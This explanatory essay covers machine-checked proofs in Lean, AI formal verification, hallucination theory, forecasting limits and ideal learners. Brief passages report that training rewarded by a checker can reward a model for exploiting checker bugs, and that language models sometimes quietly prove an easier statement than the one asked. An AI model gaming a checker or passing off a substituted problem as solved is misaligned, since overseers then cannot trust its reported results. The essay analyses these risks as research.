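| `theorem socrates_is_mortal` | This theorem has a name. |
| `(Being : Type) (Man Mortal : Being → Prop)` | There are beings, and each may or may not be a man, and may or may not be mortal. |
| `(socrates : Being)` | Socrates is one of these beings. |
| `(all_men : ∀ x, Man x → Mortal x)` | Assume that every man is mortal. |
| `(is_man : Man socrates) :` | Assume that Socrates is a man. |
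| `Mortal socrates :=` | The claim is that Socrates is mortal. |
| `all_men socrates is_man` | The proof applies the general rule to Socrates. |

The assumption `all_men` works like a function that takes a being and a proof that it is a man, and returns a proof that it is mortal. If the last line were only `is_man`, Lean would reject the proof, because `is_man` shows that Socrates is a man, not that he is mortal.

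A small part of Lean called the kernel makes this comparison. Hardly anyone writes a long proof at this level of detail. People and AI models mostly write commands called tactics, which make Lean work out the small steps, and they build on Mathlib, a shared library of existing theorems. The kernel then checks the small steps, so if a tactic is faulty, Lean normally rejects the proof rather than accepting a false theorem.

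### Reliable results from an unreliable source

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense when it writes proofs, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. This is right as long as the checker almost never accepts an invalid proof. Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's attempts at a theorem is valid. With a perfect checker, the model needs about a thousand attempts on average, but any proof that passes is valid. If the checker lets through 1% of invalid proofs, about ten of them pass for every valid one, and 91% of accepted proofs are wrong. Even an excellent human referee, who missed only 1% of invalid proofs, would therefore be of little use as the checker. To reduce the share of accepted proofs that are wrong to 0.1%, the checker can let through only about one invalid proof in a million.

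The checker also helps the model search for proofs. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) describes Baldur, an early system that wrote a whole proof in Isabelle's language and, if it failed, tried again with the error message. Together with another tool, Baldur proved nearly 66% of its test theorems. Developers can also use a proof checker to train reasoning models, in place of a program that checks only final answers.

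A proof that only partly passes a machine check is much weaker evidence than one that passes completely, because the few places with errors may contain all the difficulty. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a computer scientist who was convinced he had solved a major problem because Lean marked only a few errors in his proof.

Checking each result before building on it also prevents errors from compounding. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, rewritten it so that a computer can check it. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, this took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, and the final version uses about 29,500 smaller theorems. If each smaller theorem had independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the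 chance of all being right would have been less than one in a trillion. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026), an earlier attempt stalled when the agents lost track of the project, and they succeeded using a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

### Proofs about software

A theorem can also state that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing. Proving such theorems used to take a huge amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the proof's length as 200,000 lines, for a program of 8,700 lines.

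*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a few weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They guarantee that each program will finish normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs assume that the program does one thing at a time, on a RISC-V chip with a fixed amount of memory, and that Linux behaves as the researchers' mathematical model describes.

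The libraries may still have other bugs. A library that turned every photograph into grey squares without crashing would pass, unless its test program happened to check the picture. Claude also had to fix some libraries before it could prove anything about them, and it failed to find proofs for some other targets. The comparison with seL4 therefore overstates AI's achievement, because the seL4 proof shows that the program does what its specification requires, which is much harder to prove than the absence of crashes.

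The Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to prove that the messaging app Signal's compiled encryption code matches its specification. The agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review.

### Errors in refereed proofs

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. Referees sometimes fill in a step that isn't true. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes Georges Gonthier's 2005 version of the proof for the proof checker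 Rocq, which runs to about 60,000 lines.

Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap that took about a year to repair. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medal winner, had a theorem that was false. Carlos Simpson published an argument against it in 1998, but Voevodsky went on believing it until 2013. Experiences like this led him to take up proof assistants.

Referees cannot always verify a long proof. Twelve referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres and were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project that completed a machine-checked version in 2014.

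These cases don't show how common errors are. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in the 1990s that as many as a third of papers in mathematics journals might contain mistakes, including false theorems, but he called his evidence anecdotal. The famous theorems that people have formalised have held up, though people tend to choose proofs they already trust. AI can now formalise long proofs in days, so somebody could estimate the error rate by formalising a random sample of published papers.

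### Whether the statement says what its author meant

The kernel does not check what words mean. If someone replaced `Mortal` with `Immortal` throughout the Socrates example, the kernel would accept the proof that Socrates is immortal.

A small slip in stating a theorem can change its meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Without the word "positive" it is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Other slips make a theorem trivial to prove. If the assumptions accidentally require *x* to be both above 3 and below 2, they contradict each other, and any conclusion follows. Jones warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (2026) that language models sometimes replace the original question with an easier one and prove that instead.

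In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex translate 150 competition problems into Isabelle's language, and it got 38 (25%) completely right. Newer models are far better, but people make mistakes too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the English and Lean versions did not fully match for more than half of a widely used set of 488 problems, though some of the differences were only simplifications. Earlier papers had reported 97% accuracy for translating problems and 69% for proving them, which suggests about 67% for doing both. When a proof counted only if it proved the original English problem, the figure was about 36%.

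In mathematics, people can usually close this gap by reading carefully, because even a very long proof may have a short statement. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers is 17 million lines long, but people can check what it proves by reading only the statement and the definitions it uses, many of which have been in Mathlib for years. Understanding why the result is true takes much longer. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), that the computer is "way pickier than I am", but that he does not yet understand the proof.

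The gap is wider for software, because programmers often don't write down what a program is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, each of which broke some rule the software was meant to follow. In one method, Claude Mythos 5 tried to prove in ordinary language that the code was correct and looked for places where the proof failed. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. Models are improving at such inferences. Using a different method, code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug without the rules and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain may come from remembering the bugs, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model recalled when asked.

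Even a written specification can leave out an obvious requirement. *Who watches the watchers* examines a compression program with a Lean proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a program that left its input unchanged would also satisfy it.

### Whether the real system matches the model

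An AI agent also ran the compression program more than 105 million times on inputs designed to break it, and found bugs only in parts that the proofs did not cover. This is good evidence for the proofs, but bugs in the unproved parts can still affect users, who run the whole program.

Some developers admit that their proofs may not match their programs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for proving which language model wrote a reply. The system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and a working program, and its developers do not promise that the three match. Other developers have announced more than they proved. Gunton's *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) discusses a bug in a system whose developers had announced that all its core components were verified, although the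 proofs established strong properties only for certain parts. Symbolic Software, a rival of Cryspen, says in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) that it found five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, which are sold as highly reliable. Cryspen disputes the criticism.

### Bugs in the checker

Kernels have bugs too. Lean's July 2026 release notes describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Days later, Ramana Kumar used AI to help write a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too. According to Lean, Kumar had exploited a different bug in each checker. The developers released a fix an hour after someone reported the problem, as skybrian recounts in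 *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The fault can lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsense proof as correct because of a bug in how it splits text.

Using several checkers protects well against accidental errors, because programs written separately seldom have the same bug. It is less effective against deliberate deception, since a deceiver can look for a bug in each checker. Training adds to this risk if developers reward a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, because they then also reward it for exploiting bugs.

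The people who checked the Riemann proof took precautions against this. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they removed any code that could interfere and ran several checkers on the rest. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those formal proofs still assume that the rules themselves are consistent, and the rules cannot prove their own consistency, by Gödel's theorem. Checks are also quick to repeat. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* lists a newer program that checks all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes.

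*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year a false proof will pass the checker and also survive scrutiny by people and AI. Kumar's false proof did not survive such scrutiny, because anyone who reviewed it could see the trick. A formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem seems the greater danger at present, because no checker can detect the mismatch and it can happen without trickery.

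### How much reasoning a computer could check

Optimists expect machine-checked proof to become routine in software. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than code written by hand. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* addresses the shortage of specifications by generating them automatically. When AI translates programs from one language into another, the rule that each new program must behave like the old one provides a specification for every program. People have to check only that rule, however many programs there are, and Theorem Labs reports that the work went 350 times faster than by hand. But the method relies on the old program to define what the new one should do, so any bugs in the old program become part of the specification.

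Somebody still has to decide what new software should do. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using it.

Some reasoning outside mathematics and software also follows written rules. French researchers created a programming language called Catala for turning tax and benefit law into code. While translating the rules for family benefits, they found a bug in the government's software. A law that requires "reasonable care" is harder to write formally than a tax threshold, because courts decide what it means case by case.

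Most everyday reasoning has a different problem. Suppose someone argues that a café will be busy today because it is Saturday and the café is always busy on Saturdays. The argument has the same form as the one about Socrates, and Lean would accept it. But no proof can settle the only real doubt, which is whether the café will be busy this Saturday too.

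## Reasoning from uncertain knowledge and predicting an uncertain world

Suppose a café is busy on nine Saturdays in ten. Someone who applies the rule "the café is busy on Saturdays" without error will still be wrong one Saturday in ten. The limit on precision is therefore lower when a reasoner learns its premises from experience than it is in mathematics. How much lower depends on how good the evidence is and how predictable the world is.

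### Rules that are nearly true

In 2000 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced Robust Logic, a way of reasoning with uncertain premises. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, illustrates it with a story in which Bob insults Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue takes revenge on Bob. In ordinary logic, the rule might be "if someone insults a person you like, you will take revenge". One person who forgives such an insult makes this rule false. The rule also omits other motives for revenge, so nobody can use it to conclude that a person will not take revenge.

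A rule in Robust Logic is an approximate equivalence. A rule about revenge, for example, lists several conditions, any one of which predicts revenge, and the list must correctly predict, with high probability, both when people take revenge and when they don't. A learner can test this on examples it has not seen. Valiant takes this standard of success from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a theory he founded in 1984.

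Confirming that a rule is highly accurate takes a lot of evidence. A rule that errs on a share ε of cases passes *n* random tests in a row with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a rule errs on less than 1% of cases, a learner needs about 300 tests without a failure. For an error rate below 0.01%, it needs about 30,000.

### How errors in rules add up

Most people can combine rules they learned separately to work out something nobody has taught them, such as that Aristotle did not own a coffee machine. Valiant calls this chaining. A system using Robust Logic keeps a description of the current situation, applies a rule to it, adds the conclusion to the description and moves on to the next rule.

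The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound). If a conclusion depends on two rules that are each right 90% of the time, the chance that either fails is at most 20%, so the conclusion is right at least 80% of the time. With ten rules that are each right 99% of the time, the conclusion is right at least 90% of the time. In general, a conclusion that depends on *n* rules, each with an error rate of ε, has an accuracy of at least 1 − *n*ε.

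The compounding law gives almost the same answers here, 81% and 90.4%, but only if the errors are independent. The union bound holds however the errors are related, even in the worst case, where the second rule fails only when the first one works. But its guarantee falls to zero for a hundred rules at 99%, where the compounding law gives 37%. To guarantee 90% over a hundred rules, each must be right 99.9% of the time, and confirming that takes about 3,000 tests per rule without a failure.

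The guarantee also assumes that each rule is as accurate where the reasoner uses it as where the reasoner learned it. Suppose a customer has found that coffee takes more than ten minutes on 90% of weekdays when the café is busy. If this rule is equally accurate on busy Saturdays, then together with the rule about Saturdays it guarantees at least an 80% chance of a long wait this Saturday. But if the owner brings in extra staff every Saturday, the rule about waiting may fail every time. The customer can discover this only by going on a Saturday or asking someone who has.

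### Making relations explicit

Valiant thinks language models could come closer to this kind of sound chaining if developers changed the text they learn from. In ordinary text, the reader has to work out who did what to whom. Valiant would have software analyse each sentence and label its words with this information. "Bob" would be labelled as someone who insults, "Joe" as both someone insulted and someone liked, and "Sue" as someone who likes. The pattern that predicts revenge then becomes a combination of four labels, two of them on the same word. Algorithms can learn lists of such combinations efficiently if each combination is short.

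An earlier version of Robust Logic needed a separate variable per relation for every pair of positions in the text, or about a million variables per relation for a 1,000-word passage. Labels instead lengthen the text by a fixed factor, which Valiant hopes to keep to about ten or less. A model trained on labelled text would output labels as well as words, so later steps could use the labels directly.

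However, the labels lose some information. If Sue likes Joe and, nearby, Joan likes Bill, the labels show that Sue and Joan each like someone, but not whom. A system that applied the revenge rule to the labels alone would wrongly predict that Joan will take revenge on Bob too. Valiant replies that a real system would learn whatever rule passed its tests on real text, which would rule out such mistakes. That is reasonable, but it means the proof about what algorithms can learn does not exactly cover what the system would learn.

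Nobody has yet tested the proposal. In 2008 Loizos Michael and Valiant found that an earlier form of Robust Logic helped predict missing words, but they did not use these labels and their experiment was small enough to run on a laptop. Valiant lists open questions, including whether the rules behind ordinary language are simple enough to learn and whether the method would save energy overall. The software that adds the labels will also make mistakes, and by the union bound those add to the errors in the rules.

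### Why language models state falsehoods

Some premises are missing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, one that developers have trained on text but not yet refined, would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in that text were true. Their proof compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them drawn from the training text and half of them random falsehoods. Anyone can use the model to sort the pile, by accepting each statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly:

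error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − *V*/*E* − δ

*V* is the number of valid answers to a question and *E* the number of false ones. For a birthday, *V*/*E* is 2/364, because there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because when δ is large, scaling those probabilities up or down would make the model fit the text better.

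The sorting error is large for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many of these facts a model has never seen. The method uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections that, with 100 million training examples, would lower this bound to about 18%, minus δ.

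Better reasoning can correct some falsehoods. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts. It receives the word as a few tokens, which makes counting letters hard. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. But reasoning cannot recover a birthday that appears nowhere in the model's data, so the model has to look it up or answer "I don't know".

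### Learning to abstain

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models don't have to hallucinate, although several writers have concluded that they always will. It would be easy to build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound on the error rate applies only to models that closely imitate their training text, and developers can train a model not to.

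Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it will get about 64 right and 36 wrong, whereas if it abstains on the questions it doesn't know, it will get 60 right and none wrong. A test that counts only correct answers will score it higher for guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

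They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With this penalty, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so the guesser in the example scores 64 − 108 = −44 and the model that abstains scores 60.

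New tests might not be enough to prevent overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of grading, but adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one. A model can therefore learn to sound sure whatever the tests reward.

Abstaining improves precision but reduces coverage. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a 50-question test in which an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing stopped two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from hallucinating at all. But both refused to answer 10% of the questions they had enough evidence to answer. Kalai and colleagues mention theoretical work that finds a similar trade-off for many kinds of language, where a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to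 produce some valid ones. A better reasoner can lose less coverage by telling more accurately which of its answers are right.

### Irreducible error

Even a reasoner with plenty of evidence and perfect logic will make some mistakes if the world is unpredictable. Irreducible error is the error that the best possible predictor would still make with the information available. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best strategy is to predict heads every time, which is wrong on 30% of tosses. In experiments of this kind, many people predict heads about 70% of the time and tails the rest, so they are right on about 58% of tosses (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A perfect reasoner would be right 12 percentage points more often, and greater intelligence could not improve on that.

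Forecasters who give probabilities can measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25. Someone who knows the bias and forecasts 70% scores 0.21 on average, and nobody can expect to do better. A forecaster who estimates the bias from 100 tosses scores only about 0.002 worse on average, so more tosses would improve the score very little.

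The error in predicting a coin toss is irreducible only for someone who cannot see how the coin leaves the hand. When the mathematician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues used a machine to toss a coin in exactly the same way each time, it always landed the same way up. More information can therefore lower the minimum error, but for many systems each improvement requires far more information than the last.

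### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. Suppose that forecasters measure today's weather with an error *e* and that errors double every day. After *T* days, the error is *e* × 2ᵀ. If a forecast stops being useful when the error reaches a size *E*, it stays useful for

*T* = log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Doubling the accuracy of the measurements adds one day to this horizon. Measurements a thousand times as accurate add about ten days (log₂ 1,000), and another ten days would require measurements a million times as accurate as the original ones. More reasoning about the same measurements does not change *e*, so even a perfect forecaster could not predict beyond the horizon.

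The real limit may be stricter, with a maximum forecast range that better instruments could not extend. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in whole storms and then spread to larger scales. In a standard theory of turbulence, each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest feature they can measure, they extend the forecast by only about 63% as much as the previous halving did. If the first halving adds a day, all possible halvings together add 1/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7 days.

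Simulations that Fuqing Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 suggest that forecasters have not yet reached the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. The researchers estimated that making current measurement errors ten times smaller would extend forecasts of everyday weather by up to five days. They expected much less improvement for small features such as thunderstorms.

### AI weather models

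Traditional weather forecasts come from supercomputers that solve the equations of air flow. The calculation adds its own errors because it has to approximate anything smaller than its grid cells. A better model can remove some of these errors without new measurements.

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the main physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. A year later its successor, GenCast, beat the centre's ensemble, a set of physical forecasts from slightly different starting points, on 97% of 1,320 measures. GenCast could produce a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. The European centre has run its own AI model alongside its physical models since February 2025.

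In June 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its model predicted the positions of tropical cyclones five days ahead about as accurately as the European ensemble did three and a half days ahead. That is a modest gain of a day and a half, but if errors doubled daily, forecasters would need measurements almost three times as accurate to match it.

AI has also raised doubts about how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, and its forecasts then remained useful for more than 30 days, about twice the traditional limit. But they chose the adjustments by looking at what the weather did later, which no forecaster can do. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found that in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, very small errors grow far too slowly. A model with that flaw would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it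 is, so the 30-day result is weak evidence that real forecasts could be useful that far ahead.

### AI against expert forecasters

Wars, elections and prices are harder to study than the weather because nobody has equations for them. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with people on questions about future events, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. Its human experts are superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests.

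In October 2025 the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Always answering 50% would give about 0.25. As a rough guide, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who was equally confident about every question would get 0.081 by being right 91% of the time and 0.101 by being right 89% of the time. The human score was for the median forecast of a group, which tends to be more accurate than a typical member's.

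Models' scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute expected them to match the superforecasters in about November 2026 if that trend continued, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. If the trend held, the best models are now roughly level with the best human forecasters. The scores do not show how much more either could improve, because nobody knows the irreducible error for questions like these.

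### Does unpredictability make intelligence less useful?

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) attributes to Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence the argument that limits to prediction leave little for a superhuman intelligence to gain. The number of possible futures multiplies with every step ahead, so considering them all takes exponentially more resources. If each week could go in ten different ways, a planner with a thousand times as much computing power could look only three weeks further ahead.

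Lawrence argues in *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a response to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that beyond a certain time things become "too misty to compute", a passage Sotala's essay quotes. In *review of superintelligence* (2016), Lawrence compares intelligence to the precision of machine tools. Engineers greatly improved that precision at first, but no mechanical tool can shave off a single atom. Nineteenth-century machinists did not know about atoms, and we may be equally unaware of what limits intelligence.

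Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. The main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting contest about world events. Its superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Many of them spent only a few hours a day on it, so they probably did not consider vastly more possibilities than the others, but they seem to have chosen better ones to consider. This counts against the claim that predicting three times as far ahead must take exponentially more work.

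However, it shows only that most people are far from the limit. The superforecasters could be close to it. Sotala doubts that they are, because people can imagine only about three causes interacting, through about six steps. Their small working memory is probably the reason. One economist used inflation, unemployment and exchange rates to predict fairly accurately how Poland would change after socialism, but did not foresee that the government would be slow to close unproductive factories. A system that could handle many more causes might have included the government's caution, or added it after the first mistake.

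Sotala also notes that predictability depends on the forecaster. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory of the atmosphere. But forecasts of world politics approach chance three to five years ahead, and superforecasters have shown no ability to foresee rare shocks such as the 11 September 2001 attacks. Superforecasters could still answer questions about what would follow, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. Sotala therefore expects a superhuman system to succeed by reacting well as events unfold, much as a chess expert beats a novice without planning the whole game.

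A small advantage in prediction can also matter a lot if a reasoner can use it many times. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets does hardly better than chance on any one of them, but has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets and is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000. Anderson and Lawrence's argument is stronger for plans that depend on a single distant event, where the reasoner cannot average out bad luck or revise the plan.

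The two sides disagree mainly about how far the best human forecasters are from the irreducible error. ForecastBench may help settle this. If AI scores level off near those of the superforecasters while the same models keep improving at other kinds of reasoning, the superforecasters were probably close to the limit for such questions. If AI scores keep falling well below 0.081, the superforecasters were not close to that limit.

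## The best possible learner and how close people are to it

Irreducible error limits a reasoner that has already learned everything it can. A reasoner with only a few examples faces a different limit, because many rules usually fit the examples and it has to choose among them. Mathematicians have described an ideal way to choose, and some researchers think people already come close to it.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

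A tiny version of the number game uses only the numbers 1 to 4, so there are 16 possible hidden sets. If a player learns that 1 and 2 belong to the set and 3 does not, only two sets fit, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 4}. A player who expects powers of two will say that 4 belongs, and one who expects small numbers will say that it doesn't. If all 16 sets are equally likely, each player has a 50% chance of being right. The chance is the same whichever three numbers the player learns about, because two sets always remain, one with the fourth number and one without it.

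This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in a general form in 1996. If every possible rule gets equal weight, all learners have the same average accuracy on cases they have not seen. A learner can beat chance only if its inductive bias favours the kinds of rules that actually occur.

In a paper described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues use the theorem to argue for a stronger conclusion, that no intelligence is truly general. They say that the human brain can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems, and that people think their own intelligence is general because they can't see their blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected that similar arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence.

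The theorem gives little support to the claim that these blind spots matter. Treating all 16 sets as equally likely is the same as deciding whether each number belongs by tossing a fair coin, and nobody can predict fair coin tosses. In the full game, with numbers up to 100, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. Fewer than 2⁵⁰ descriptions are shorter than 50 bits, so fewer than one set in a quadrillion has a pattern that lets someone describe it in less than half the space of a full list. For most of the others, a learner can do little except memorise the answers. A brain that ignores nearly all possible problems may therefore be missing very little.

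### How many examples a good assumption saves

PAC learning, Valiant's theory from 1984, puts a number on the value of a good bias. Suppose a learner has a list of |*H*| candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. The learner wants a rule that errs on at most a share ε of new cases, and will accept a probability δ of ending up with a worse one. It has enough random examples if their number, *m*, satisfies

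*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

To see why, take a rule that errs on more than a share ε of cases. It fits all of *m* random examples with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). By the union bound, the probability that at least one such rule on the list fits them all is below |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). The formula gives the value of *m* at which this bound falls to δ.

Let ε and δ both be 1%. A player who considers every possible set of the numbers from 1 to 100 has a list of 2¹⁰⁰ rules and needs about 7,400 examples. A player with a list of 2²⁰ rules, or about a million, needs about 1,850. Both use each example equally well, and the second player needs a quarter as many only because they ruled out nearly all the sets in advance. Each halving of the list beforehand saves about 69 examples. But if the true rule isn't on the shorter list, the guarantee no longer applies.

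The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, but fewer are often enough. A player who only memorised the answers for numbers drawn at random would have a 99% chance of knowing at least 99 of the hundred after about 650 draws.

Choosing the examples can reduce the number needed even further. Suppose the player knows that the hidden set contains every number from some point upwards. There are 101 such sets, counting the empty one, and the formula gives a figure of about 920 random examples. A player who can choose which numbers to ask about needs only seven questions, halving the remaining range each time.

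### Solomonoff induction

A PAC learner still needs someone to supply the list of rules. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a learner whose list contains every possible computer program. It discards the programs whose output contradicts the data so far and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. Each program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program counts about a thousand times as much as one ten bits longer.

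This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate it in *Universal Intelligence* with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, which follows from the formula 2*k*. But 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then gives 58. Solomonoff's learner would favour 10, because 2*k* takes a shorter program.

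The Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros have a low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop. For a trillion random digits, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves.

Solomonoff proved that his learner's total error has a limit. Suppose some process, μ, generates an endless sequence of ones and zeros, and a program of *K*(μ) bits can calculate its probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the learner's probability of a one and the true probability, and square it. The expected sum of all these squares is at most

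(ln 2 / 2) × *K*(μ)

If the process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the sum is at most about 347, however long the sequence is. The average avoidable error per step therefore falls towards zero, although irreducible error remains.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when nothing is random. All the programs together start with a total weight of at most 1, and the true program has a weight of 2 to the power −*K*. Whenever the learner predicts wrongly, the programs that gave the wrong answer had at least half of the remaining weight, and the learner discards them all. After *K* mistakes, only the true program can be left. The learner therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes on a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, however long the process runs.

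By this standard, a learner could need very little evidence. Physicists can write the basic equations of known physics on one page. Suppose a program for them takes 10,000 bits, far less than a typical photograph. The bound on the sum of squared errors would then be only about 3,500, whereas people needed centuries of experiments to find those equations. However, the learner would also have to work out the current state of whatever it was predicting, which might take many more bits than the laws. The bound also limits errors rather than time, so the learner could wait a very long time for an informative observation.

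No computer can carry out Solomonoff's procedure, because no algorithm can always tell a program that will eventually produce output from one that never will. Programmers can build much weaker versions. Case and Danger describe one in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It has some built-in assumptions about pictures and looks for short programs that explain visual puzzles. It solved only 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but it cost less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. Genewein and colleagues regard training language models as another approximation, because a model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it.

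### Universal AI and the Legg–Hutter measure

Solomonoff's learner only makes predictions, but Marcus Hutter's Universal AI, or AIXI, also acts. It starts with a weight for every environment that a computer could simulate, updates the weights after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

Legg and Hutter describe a simple environment with a playground slide. An agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom and nothing for climbing, but a larger reward for sliding down afterwards. An agent that considers only its next reward will rest. AIXI plans ahead, so it will climb. It also explores, since what it discovers may bring larger rewards later, and it stops exploring once it knows enough about its environment.

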